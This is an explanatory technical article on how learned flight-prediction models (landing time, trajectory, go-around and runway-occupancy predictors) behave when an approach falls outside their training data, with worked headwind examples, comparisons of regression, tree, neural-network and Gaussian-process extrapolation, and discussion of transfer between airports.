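# How learned flight-prediction models behave when an approach falls outside their training data

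## Learned predictions of an approach, and what lies outside their training data

An approach is the part of a flight in which an aircraft descends and lines up to land. Controllers, airlines and airports need to forecast when an aircraft will reach the runway, which path it will take, and whether it will land on the first attempt. Older tools compute these forecasts from aircraft performance data and the equations of motion. Researchers now often use machine learning instead, fitting a model to records of thousands of past approaches so that it predicts what happens next from the measurements available at one moment. Such a model can learn patterns that the equations leave out, such as the shortcuts controllers give when traffic allows. But it learns only from those past flights, and it still returns a prediction when the wind, the airport or the procedure is unlike anything in them.

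### From descent to touchdown

The first useful forecast for an airliner 70 nautical miles (130 km) from Incheon, South Korea, is its landing time. Airport staff use it to assign ground resources and plan the order of arrivals, and a wrong order causes needless delay. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (Kim, Yoon and Lee, 2025) describes a model trained on arrivals at Incheon during 2023. The model uses two minutes of positions for all the arriving aircraft in the area to predict each one's remaining flight time. Its average error is 38 seconds, compared with 113 seconds for a linear regression on the same data.

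Much of the uncertainty arises close to the airport, where controllers hold aircraft, slow them down or turn them off their route to keep them apart. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (2025), a study of Singapore Changi airport, therefore predicts only the time at which an aircraft will cross a boundary 50 nautical miles from the airport. An optimiser then plans the rest of the flight.

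Nearer the runway, a model can also predict an aircraft's path. Barratt, Kochenderfer and Boyd (2018), in *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data*, grouped radar tracks at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) into typical paths and fitted a probability distribution around each. Engineers can use such models to forecast conflicts between aircraft and to test new equipment in simulation, but an unrealistic path can lead them to miss a conflict or predict a false one.

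The aircraft then joins the final approach, the last, straight part. Its track over the ground now varies little, and the main unknown is its time-to-fly, the time it needs from a given distance to the runway threshold. When controllers space arrivals by a fixed distance, that distance takes longer to cover in a strong headwind, so fewer aircraft land per hour. De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, describe a tool from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, that converts the required time gap into a distance and marks it on the controller's screen. The aircraft end up too close together if the prediction understates how much the follower will close up, while too large a margin leaves the runway idle. They put the gain in landings and take-offs at up to 5% in light wind, and more in strong wind.

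Models also predict runway occupancy time, which matters because two aircraft may not occupy one runway at the same time. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) defines it for an arrival as the time from crossing the threshold to leaving the runway. If a model predicts too short a time, the next aircraft may arrive while the runway is still occupied. *Model Generalization in Arrival Runway Occupancy Time Prediction by Feature Equivalences* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that gives controllers a prediction 75 to 120 seconds before the aircraft reaches the threshold. The paper cites an estimate for London Heathrow that saving five seconds per aircraft would add 1 to 1.5 movements an hour. The model's average errors were also about five seconds, at 3.7 seconds for Washington National, 4.7 for Phoenix and 6.8 for Miami.

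The reported 32% to 47% reduction in uncertainty compares the model's average error with the standard deviation of occupancy times, which is a lenient baseline. If the times followed a bell curve, always predicting the mean at Washington would give an average error of about 4.4 seconds. The model's average error is 3.7 seconds, a more modest improvement.

The crew must also keep the aircraft stable throughout the final approach. An approach is unstable if its speed, descent rate, path or configuration is outside set limits at a set height. An unstable approach can end in a hard landing or a runway excursion, where the aircraft leaves the runway surface. The usual remedy is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and usually tries again, but crews seldom do this. *A Tunnel Gaussian Process Model for Learning Interpretable Flight's Landing Parameters* (Goh, Lim and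 colleagues, 2020) cites industry figures of about 1,000 unstable approaches a day, of which crews abandon about 30. The paper's model learns the normal spread of positions and speeds from a month of landings at Changi, so that a display can show controllers and crews when a flight strays from it.

Go-arounds burn fuel, make noise, take up runway capacity and add to the workload of crews and controllers. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for JFK that re-estimates the probability of a go-around every half mile over the last 10 nautical miles. Depending on the distance, it warned of 86% to 93% of the go-arounds still to come, and 34% to 60% of its warnings were right. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the team chose the warning thresholds using the same test flights on which it then scored the model.

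Ding and colleagues accepted many false alarms because they judged failing to predict a go-around to be much worse. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) treats false alarms as "especially undesirable". The better choice depends on what people do with a warning. A false alarm matters little if a controller only watches the flight more closely, but it matters a good deal if a crew breaks off a good approach because of it.

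### What the data contain and omit

Most of these models learn from surveillance data, most commonly ADS-B, the position and speed messages that aircraft broadcast. According to Olive and Strohmeier, in *Flight tracking technologies*, a message can carry the aircraft's identity and wake category, its position and altitude, its ground speed, track and vertical rate, and the uncertainty of these values. Anyone with a receiver can collect these messages, which is why public archives cover so many airports. Ren, Zhong and colleagues, in *Review of ADS-B Data Usage with the Focus on Data Cleaning*, list missing points, irregular sampling and anomalies among the flaws in the records, and warn that cleaning can alter the data's original characteristics.

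The larger problem is that ADS-B leaves out information that affects the approach. It has no field for the aircraft's weight, although a heavier aircraft flies its approach faster. Nguyen and colleagues use the maximum landing weight of each aircraft type as a numerical input, but that figure is the same for a full aircraft and a half-empty one. ADS-B also omits controllers' spoken instructions and the crew's plan. Radar can fill part of the gap by interrogating the transponders of aircraft within range. The replies can include the airspeed and the altitude selected in the autopilot, and analysts can work out the wind from them.

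Flight recorder data, logged on board, are far richer, with over 2,000 parameters in a typical recording according to Olive and Strohmeier. Airlines own these data and restrict access to them because they can expose commercial strategy. Each recording also covers only one aircraft, so it shows in detail how a crew flew an approach but leaves out, for example, the slow aircraft ahead that made the controller intervene. No airline's archive covers all the traffic at an airport, so a model of spacing or landing order needs surveillance data.

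### The training distribution and two ways to leave it

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and outcomes from which the training data were drawn. It is often narrower than the size of a dataset suggests. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) uses about 19,000 landings at Zürich and 20,000 at Dublin, all from October and November 2019. Nguyen and colleagues had three days of data from May 2019 for each airport.

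In symbols, let *x* stand for the inputs (position, speed, wind and so on) and *y* for the outcome, such as the time-to-fly. The training distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) splits into two factors:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first factor is how often each input occurs. The second is how the outcome depends on the input. Either can change.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes. An aircraft that flies the last six nautical miles at an airspeed of 140 knots needs 166 seconds with a 10-knot headwind and 216 seconds with a 40-knot headwind. A winter with many more strong-headwind days doesn't change these times. But if the training data held few such days, the model had little evidence from which to learn flight times in strong headwinds, and it now has to predict them much more often.

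Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose an airport redesigns an arrival route and adds eight miles to it. At 240 knots the extra distance takes two minutes, so an aircraft at the same point, height and speed as earlier ones now lands two minutes later. A model trained on the old records will predict that it lands two minutes too early. A test of the inputs alone may detect no change, at least until the aircraft turns where the old route did not.

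The kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. Kim and colleagues' model has no weather input, so a wind change that its position data do not reveal is a concept shift, in which similar tracks lead to different landing times. Barratt and colleagues state that their method cannot test new procedures at all, because it fits only historical data.

### Three questions about one flight

Before relying on a prediction, an operator might ask whether the flight is within the conditions the model was built for, whether it resembles the training data, and whether the prediction will be wrong. The answers can differ, although people often treat these as one question.

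The first concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. Engineers write it down in advance, and aviation regulators also use the concept. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) builds the ODD from ranges of environmental parameters such as wind and temperature, operational ones such as altitude and speed, and the health of the system itself. The list can be incomplete. The paper uses "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD only because the engineers left out a parameter. This plausibly happened at JFK, where one runway closed for rebuilding from April to November 2019. An ODD that specified wind, visibility and aircraft type, but not which runways were open, would not distinguish traffic during the closure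 from traffic before it.

The second question is whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike those the training distribution produces. This is judged against the training data rather than a specification, and the two need not match. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a camera-based system that finds the runway in an image. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images fell inside the ODD they had set. Trajectory models use other inputs but could have the same mismatch. The training distribution also has no sharp boundary, so there is no exact speed at which a strong headwind becomes an unfamiliar one.

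The third question concerns the particular model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. A predicted time is never exactly right, so for flight models the definition needs a tolerance: the input is in scope if the error |*f*(*x*) − *y*| is no larger than some acceptable *ε*, where *f*(*x*) is the prediction. An out-of-model-scope input is one on which the model errs unacceptably, whether or not it resembles the training data. Nobody can check this directly during the flight, because the true value of *y* comes only with the landing. (The term has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), again on a camera system, applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the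 model's prediction relies.)

Kim and colleagues describe an arrival that passes the first two tests and fails the third. Two airliners, Air Canada 063 and Korean Air 856, were approaching Incheon from different directions, and the Korean Air flight had the shorter route left. The controller gave Air Canada 063 a shortcut because there was enough room behind the aircraft ahead of it, and it landed first. Three models that treat each aircraft separately predicted the opposite order, although any sensible ODD for Incheon arrivals would include both flights and the training data held similar situations. A fourth model, which considers all the aircraft together, got the order right, so the same flight was out of scope for three models and in scope for the fourth. The result also depends on the tolerance, since the three models' landing times were generally close and an airport that needed only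 accurate times, not the correct order, might have accepted them.

Conversely, a model can predict well on a flight outside its training data. Suppose a time-to-fly model is trained at a single airport, and an aircraft is on a straight six-mile final approach to a different one, in light wind and at an ordinary speed. The training data doesn't include the runway, its elevation or its surroundings, so an OOD test that uses those features rejects the flight. But the time still follows from distance and ground speed, and a model that has learned to rely on those two will predict it well.

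The best measurements of how often the answers to the second and third questions differ come from image classifiers. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that always tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch in 54 test scenarios. Even where the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also failed on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The same logic applies to aircraft, though the percentages do not, because it requires only a model that is sometimes wrong on familiar inputs and sometimes right on unfamiliar ones.

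### Rare outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

A go-around is rare, but it isn't necessarily outside a model's training data, because the conditions that lead to it are often ordinary. Ding and colleagues found 2,302 go-arounds among 585,680 JFK flights, or 0.39%. In August 2019 one of their flights, BWA550, broke off its approach 4.93 nautical miles from the runway. As it flew from 10 to 6.5 miles out, an earlier version of the model estimated the probability of a go-around at between 46% and 79%, mainly because the aircraft ahead seemed likely to still be on the runway. Close spacing behind another arrival is common at JFK.

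Rare outcomes are hard to predict because they look so much like common ones. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* describes landings and go-arounds as "very poorly separated" in the data. At JFK, a model that always predicted a landing would be right 99.6% of the time but useless, because it would never predict a go-around. The trained model was right 99.7% of the time. Developers respond by training on a more even mix of landings and go-arounds or, as Ding and colleagues did, by giving errors on go-arounds more weight during training. Neither method helps with unfamiliar inputs, because there are no examples of them to reweight. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would leave most flights like BWA550 unflagged.

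Sometimes both problems occur together. JFK's runway 13R received 0.05% of arrivals, or roughly 290 flights in three years, so its go-around rate of 0.67 per 100 landings is based on about two go-arounds. Whatever its overall score, a model has little data for making predictions about that runway.

### Why a random split says little about a new airport or procedure

Developers usually test a model on past flights that they kept out of training. Ding and colleagues set aside a random 10% of their flights from 2019, 2022 and 2023 for the final test. A test flight may therefore have landed minutes after a training flight, on the same runway and in the same weather. Such a test gives a fair estimate of the average error on further flights from the same distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). A new airport or procedure has a different distribution, and the test includes no flights from it.

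Random splitting can even overstate performance on familiar traffic. Kim and colleagues cut their data into two-minute windows that start six seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 time steps. Shuffling the windows before splitting them would have filled the test set with near-copies of training examples. They instead split the year by date and tested on the last tenth. This removes most of the overlap and tests the model on later traffic, but only at Incheon. It tests the model on new procedures only if the airport introduced one in those weeks. For their camera system, Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway were too similar.

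Trajectory and timing models also need a train-test split that matches the change the developer expects. To learn how a model will perform at a new airport, the developer must leave one airport out of training entirely and test on it. Nguyen and colleagues came close, but their model always received at least 10% of the target airport's flights, so the experiment shows how much a little local data helps and not how the model performs without any. A new procedure is even harder to test because nobody has flown it. The closest substitute is an earlier change of the same kind, such as a route redesign, training on the flights before it and testing on the flights after it.

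## What different models output beyond the data they learned from

Training fits a model's predictions to the flights in the data but barely constrains its predictions for inputs far from those flights, which depend mainly on the model's mathematical form. Two models can fit the same thousand approaches equally well, yet their predictions can differ by almost half a minute for an approach in a stronger wind than any of them had.

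### A headwind stronger than any in the training data

The following example is a simplification. An aircraft flies the last 5 nautical miles to the runway straight into a steady headwind of *h* knots. Its true airspeed, the speed at which it moves through the air, stays at 140 knots. Its speed over the ground is then 140 − *h* knots, and its time-to-fly in seconds is

*t*(*h*) = 3600 × 5 / (140 − *h*)

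The headwinds on the training flights were spread evenly from 0 to 25 knots, so the flights took between 129 and 157 seconds, with an average of 142. The true time for a new flight with a 45-knot headwind is 189 seconds, because each extra knot adds more time than the last. An extra knot adds 0.9 seconds in calm air, 1.4 seconds at 25 knots and 2.0 seconds at 45 knots.

Crews raise their approach airspeed in a headwind. They add a margin to the reference speed for the aircraft's weight, commonly a third or half of the steady headwind plus an allowance for gusts, up to a limit of about 15 knots. If the crew adds half the headwind, up to that limit, the flight takes 141 seconds in a 25-knot headwind and 164 in a 45-knot headwind. The stronger wind therefore adds a little over 20 seconds, compared with more than 30 at a constant airspeed.

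| Prediction for a 45-knot headwind | Constant airspeed | Crew adds half the headwind, up to 15 knots |
|---|---|---|
| True time | 189 s | 164 s |
| Straight line through the ends of the training range | 179 s | 151 s |
| Neural network that continues the slope at the edge | 184 s | 152 s |
| Tree ensemble | about 157 s | about 141 s |
| Model that falls back to the training average | 142 s | 135 s |

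The line and the network do worse in the second column than in the first, although the wind matters less there. They do worse because the limit on the crew's margin takes effect at a headwind of 30 knots. No training flight had a headwind that strong, so the training data don't show the limit. Even a model that had learned the half-the-headwind rule perfectly would predict 153 seconds.

Measurements from climbs confirm that airspeed depends on wind and on the airline. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) studied climbs above 15,000 feet in UK airspace and found that, for the Boeing 737-800, the wind along the track and the airline were by far the most important inputs for predicting airspeed. Crews choose approach speeds by different rules, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to landing.

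### Linear regression and decision trees

Linear regression extends its line at the same slope beyond the training data. In the example it predicts 179 seconds, an error of just over 10 seconds, because the true curve bends upwards. The usual 95% prediction interval is little help in detecting this error. With 1,000 training flights and a typical scatter of 5 seconds around the line, it is ±9.8 seconds in the middle of the training range and ±9.9 seconds at 45 knots. The formula includes error in estimating the line, but not the possibility that the relation is curved.

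A better choice of input can remove the problem. If the developer supplies distance divided by ground speed instead of headwind, the true relation is a straight line and the regression gives 189 seconds. This input also accounts for the crew's extra airspeed, provided the ground speed is the one the aircraft actually flies.

A decision tree sorts flights by a series of thresholds, such as a headwind above or below 18 knots, and returns the average outcome of the training flights in the final group. Every threshold lies inside the training range. A 45-knot headwind therefore lands in the same group as a 24-knot one, and the prediction stays near 157 seconds. Random forests average many such trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the consequence in general form: the prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes,

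*ŷ* = *w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ, with no negative weights and a sum of 1,

so it can never leave their range. The paper met the problem when forecasting corn yields for years hotter and drier than any in its data. Boosted trees add up many small corrections instead of averaging, so their total can stray slightly outside the range, but it too is constant beyond the last threshold.

The spread between the trees' predictions doesn't indicate that the wind is outside the training range either. Each tree returns the same value at 45 knots as at the strongest wind in the training data, so the spread is the same at both.

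Some variants of the forest model fit a line within each neighbourhood of the data and continue its slope beyond the data. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), the ordinary forest performed worst under every shift in the inputs, and the local linear version did much better. The ordinary forest's predictions stay flat beyond the data, which is right where the true relation levels off and never produces an absurd value. But a developer who chooses trees for their accuracy on past flights is also assuming that the relation levels off, perhaps without noticing.

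### Neural networks

The most common unit in a simple neural network, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula, *f*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*, in each. Training places the boundaries between regions where the true curve bends. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outermost formula continues to apply indefinitely beyond the last boundary.

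More data from the same range doesn't change this. Rocha and colleagues trained a 12-unit network on a simple curve with 5 points and then with 150. The error inside the range fell by a factor of about eight, mostly because the boundaries moved to better places, but the network still couldn't curve outside the range.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output straightens almost immediately outside the training data, although in principle the last boundary could lie far beyond it. They fitted straight lines to networks' predictions outside the training range and always obtained an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line. They also proved that the output of very wide two-layer networks approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In the headwind example, a network that has learned the slope at 25 knots adds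 1.36 seconds per knot and predicts 184 seconds.

That good result depends on the curve being gentle. Networks in the same experiments failed on quadratic, square-root and cosine functions. They continued linear functions correctly only when the training data varied in every direction. If one input was constant throughout training, the error was much larger. Data from a single runway have this flaw because the runway's elevation never changes, which is one reason moving a model to another airport is risky.

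Rocha and colleagues tested a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and its output still diverged on both sides of the training range. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, prevents this. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the output soon levelled off.

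Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether levelling off helps on real data. They trained models to predict a structural property of proteins, using only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. On familiar sizes, every model reached an *R*² of about 0.6. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50, a plain network 0.31, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, 0.27. The researchers acknowledge that a bounded prediction isn't always better. For the aircraft in a 45-knot headwind, levelling off would give a larger error than continuing the slope.

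A third pattern is common in models with many inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks that process images and text. As the inputs grew less familiar, the predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. This happened because weights in the later layers respond to patterns common in the training data, so an unfamiliar input produced a weaker signal, and the fixed terms that each layer adds came to dominate the output. For a network trained on squared error, the constant is the average training outcome, which is 142 seconds in the example.

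Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. None of these experiments used flight data. A time-to-fly model with a few numerical inputs resembles the networks that continue the slope at the edge of their training data. A trajectory model that takes in hundreds of numbers might continue the slope or drift.

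### Why a network can be wrong and confident

A network that predicts go-arounds computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability of landing, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Suppose the score is 2.2 at the strongest headwind in the training data and rises by 0.2 for each additional knot. The probability of landing is then 90% at that headwind and 99.8% at a headwind 20 knots stronger, where the score is 6.2. The training data include no approaches in such winds, so the increase comes only from extending the score in a straight line.

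Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always output high confidence far enough from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same geometry and proposes an extra output class that dominates far from the data.

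Kang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their classifiers became less confident on unfamiliar images. That tendency may not help a go-around model. If the model's output drifts to the average, and its developers did not reweight the rare class, it will predict the overall frequency of go-arounds, which at JFK would still mean a 99.6% chance of landing.

Networks that predict a number can also output a spread, which they learn from the scatter of the training outcomes. If similar flights took similar times, the learned spread is small, and training does not make it grow where there were no flights. A common remedy is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but they can all extend the same trend and agree on the wrong value. In a synthetic test by Rocha and colleagues, such ensembles made confident but wrong predictions on inputs far from the training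 data, including the 56% of those inputs for which the exact rule, once recovered, determined the answer.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process begins with a prior, which is an expected value and a spread for every possible input. It also needs a kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′), which sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related. The most common kernel, the RBF, depends only on distance:

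*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2*ℓ*²)

The length scale *ℓ* sets how quickly the relation fades. The variance of the prediction at a new input *x*\* is

*σ*²(*x*\*) = *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) − **k**\*ᵀ(*K* + *σ*ₙ²*I*)⁻¹**k**\*

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. In the second term, **k**\* holds the kernel values between the new input and each training flight, *K* holds those between the training flights, and *σ*ₙ² is the noise variance. Far from the data, **k**\* shrinks to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and the variance to its full prior value.

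With a length scale of 10 knots, the kernel value between a flight in a 45-knot headwind and one in a 25-knot headwind is 0.14, and it falls to 0.0003 for one in a 5-knot headwind. The prediction at 45 knots therefore moves back toward the prior, and its interval widens. Whether the interval becomes wide enough to include the true time depends on the prior. If the developer sets the prior's mean and spread to those of the training times, 142 and 8 seconds, the prediction far from the training data is 142 seconds, give or take 16. The true time of 189 seconds is well outside that interval.

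Whether uncertainty widens away from the training data depends on the kernel. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) confirmed that uncertainty under an RBF kernel is low near the training points and high elsewhere. This was not true of the kernels that correspond to very wide ReLU networks, or of a periodic kernel, which treats inputs one full cycle apart as the same. On data with a repeating pattern, the periodic kernel predicted better than the RBF, with a test error of 0.014 against 0.029, but its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. In a flight model, a periodic kernel on the hour of day would treat ten o'clock in January the same as ten o'clock in July, even if the training data covered only July.

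The output depends just as much on the model's inputs. The Changi landing model of Goh and colleagues predicts the normal range of speeds from the aircraft's position alone. If an aircraft follows the usual path in an extreme headwind, its positions match the training data, so the predicted range stays as narrow as on a calm day. The display would show that the aircraft's speed was unusual, but not that the model had learned the range from flights in different conditions.

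Many developers pass the inputs through a neural network and apply the Gaussian process to the features it produces. Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023), in *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, warn that optimising this combination often destroys the reliable uncertainty estimates that were the reason for using it. If the network maps an unfamiliar wind to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the kernel treats the two as nearly identical. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) places a small Gaussian process in each leaf of a decision tree. The model returns the leaf's average near the training data, as an ordinary tree does, and shifts smoothly to the Gaussian process further away, with growing uncertainty.

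### FlowATC and queries beyond its training horizon

Generative trajectory models return a set of possible paths instead of one number. Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) describe one for the San Francisco Bay Area in *FlowATC*. They collected ADS-B messages within 60 nautical miles of the bay for 12 days in April 2026, cut them into 1.35 million overlapping windows, and used 1.15 million of those for training. Each window has 43 observed points and 43 points to predict, and each half lasts 128 seconds on average.

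The model's inputs are the time of each point and the aircraft's position and velocity in coordinates fixed to San Francisco airport. Fixed coordinates let the model learn where aircraft usually turn without charts, but also tie it to this airspace. It has no input for wind, the runway in use or controllers' instructions.

FlowATC uses flow matching. In 20 steps, its network turns random numbers into a future track that fits the observed one, and different random numbers give different tracks. The team compared it with two other models of the same size, 1.5 million parameters. One was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a track. The other was a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses the observed track into a code and decodes futures from it with some randomness.

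One of the comparison's two scores was displacement error, the distance between predicted and true positions. The team often counted only the best of 20 sampled tracks, which ignores where the other 19 went. By that measure, FlowATC's average error was 390 metres, against 460 for the diffusion model and 663 for the autoencoder. With a single sample, FlowATC's error was 1,314 metres, barely better than the 1,344 metres from assuming constant velocity.

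The likelihood score corrects for this. It fits a smooth density to 50 sampled positions and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the true position, measured in nats. Lower scores are better, and each extra nat means the density there was 2.7 times smaller. At the end of the normal horizon, the scores were 18 for FlowATC, 19 for the diffusion model and 32 for the autoencoder.

Petit and colleagues then used the models to predict positions up to 360 seconds ahead by supplying later times than any used in training. They compared the predictions with the rest of each flight's recorded track. Only 16% of the test windows had originally reached 150 seconds and fewer than 1% had reached 360, so most of these predictions were well outside the training data.

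Displacement error grew for every model. In forecasts beyond about 200 seconds, a single track from the autoencoder was closer to the truth on average than one from FlowATC. But the autoencoder did worse on the likelihood score, where lower is better. Its score rose to about 60 nats, while the scores for FlowATC and the diffusion model levelled off near 20 from about 150 seconds onwards because their sampled tracks spread out as their errors grew.

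A score of 20 nats corresponds to spreading the probability evenly over about 485 square kilometres, which is vague but reflects the real uncertainty about a position six minutes ahead. The autoencoder scored 40 nats higher, meaning its density at the true position was about 10¹⁷ times smaller. Its tracks clustered too tightly in the wrong places. The logarithm penalises confident misses severely, so a minority of flights may account for much of the average, but these are the flights for which a conflict warning would fail.

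FlowATC's result is encouraging but narrow. Only the requested time, which the model receives as an input, was unfamiliar. The airspace, season and traffic were the same as in training. The team put all of each aircraft's windows in either the training set or the test set, which tests the model on new aircraft but not on new days. The result therefore doesn't show whether the tracks would also spread out in an unusual wind, which would affect the model's input only through the aircraft's recent motion.

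In another test, the team shortened the observed history without retraining the model. They kept the most recent points and replaced the older ones with copies of the earliest point they had kept. Error stayed within 5% of normal down to about 21 points, rose steeply below 15, and reached 2.6 times its normal value with only two. Part of the increase comes from the copied points, which resemble no real flight, so the team treats the full increase as an upper limit on the effect of a short history. They measured only displacement, and only for the best of five tracks, so it is unknown whether the spread of tracks grew with the error.

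### Branches weighted by past frequency

Where traffic divides, FlowATC spreads its predicted tracks over the possible branches roughly in proportion to how often aircraft flew each one. Across 28 such points and 2,329 test flights, aircraft continued straight in 32.9% of cases, and the largest version of the model, with 20.7 million parameters, gave this outcome a probability of 32.2%. It also used each aircraft's own history, and its error score for the turn flown was 47% lower than that of a method that used only the frequencies at each point. Its 80% intervals contained the actual turn 81% of the time.

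This weighting is appropriate for traffic like that of those 12 days, but not when the frequencies change. If a runway closure sends nearly all aircraft down a branch that used to take 5% of them, and their tracks look normal up to the turn, the model still assigns only about one track in 20 to the correct branch. The best-of-20 error could remain small because it counts only the best track, even though 95% of the probability goes to paths that almost no aircraft now fly. The likelihood score would worsen by only about 3 nats. A branch that no aircraft flew during the 12 days might receive no tracks.

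The team drew 40 test windows at random and published the largest FlowATC model's predictions for all of them. In two, the sampled tracks missed the true outcome entirely, even though the traffic was familiar. Larger versions of FlowATC had smaller displacement errors than the smallest one but worse likelihood scores at the end of the prediction horizon, about 20 nats against 18. Developers who choose a model by displacement error alone may therefore choose one with a less reliable spread of predicted tracks.

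### Plausible output from unfamiliar input

With any of these models, an engineer cannot tell from a smooth, plausible prediction whether the approach resembles the training data, even if the descent is sensible and the turn is tidy. The smoothness comes from the model's form or from the past tracks it reproduces.

Physical constraints make the output even more plausible. In *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*, Pepper and Thomas (2025) built a model of climbs in upper UK airspace from 707,236 flights recorded between July and September 2019. It draws a thrust profile at random from a distribution fitted to past flights of the same aircraft type, and a standard physics model converts the profile into a climb. The sampled climbs looked very similar to real ones, and bounds designed to contain 95% of flights contained 97.2% on average. But the test flights came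 from the same three months, and the thrust distribution does not depend on the weather, so the model would draw thrust profiles from the same distribution, with the same bounds on thrust, for a January storm.

The later model by Hodgkin and colleagues takes wind and temperature as inputs. It discards the sampled climbs that are slower than 500 feet per minute, the legal minimum in UK airspace, which make up about 3% of samples. This check depends only on climb rate, so a sample can pass even if no training flight flew in similar weather.

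## Models moved to an airport they were not trained on

Moving a model to another airport changes many of its inputs, and usually the relation between inputs and outcome too. The runways have different headings and elevations, and published routes join the final approach at different points. Hills may prevent a low approach from one side, and the traffic may include more heavy freighters or more light aircraft.

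Traffic habits also differ between airports. Some controllers turn arrivals towards the runway early and slow them down, while others keep them fast and lengthen their path. Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport in Pennsylvania has no control tower, and pilots there normally fly a left-hand circuit, a rectangular path to the runway with left turns at the corners. A model trained on Butler's traffic gives left turns a high probability. At an airfield with right-hand circuits, it would often predict a turn in the wrong direction, even for an aircraft whose speed and height match the training data.

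The records also vary in quality, partly because receivers cover some places better than others. For *Amelia*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2024) assembled a month of surveillance data from each of ten US airports. To fill gaps, they interpolated 0.1% of the position records at New Orleans and almost 10% at Washington National.

In *ASCENT*, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) tested how limited training coverage affects predictions at a single airport. They trained a model on flights recorded within 5 km of Butler's runway and tested it on a dataset that reaches further out. The best of the model's five predicted paths ended about 1.2 km from the aircraft's true position after two minutes. When they removed the more distant flights from the test, the error fell to 0.6 km. Both errors may be a little too low, because the larger dataset builds on the smaller one and some test flights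 may also have been in the training data. Training data would have a similar gap at an airport where receivers lose aircraft behind a ridge.

### Which inputs carry over

How a developer describes an aircraft's position largely determines what a model can reuse at another airport. Petit and colleagues gave FlowATC absolute coordinates centred on San Francisco airport. An aircraft near Dublin is about 8,000 km from that origin, some 60 times further than any training point. Re-centring the coordinates on Dublin would bring the numbers back within the training range, but the model would then predict San Francisco's turns for aircraft approaching Dublin over the Irish Sea.

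Runway-centred coordinates remove the runway's position and direction. If an aircraft is *x* miles east and *y* miles north of the threshold, and the runway heading is *ψ*, then

*d* = −(*x* sin *ψ* + *y* cos *ψ*) and *c* = *x* cos *ψ* − *y* sin *ψ*

Here *d* is the distance to the threshold along the runway's extended centreline, and *c* is the sideways offset from that line. An aircraft ten miles out on the centreline has *d* = 10 and *c* = 0 at every airport, so these coordinates suit a time-to-fly model for the final approach. They help less further out, because aircraft with the same *d* and *c* may be about to turn towards the runway at one airport and still be flying away from it at another.

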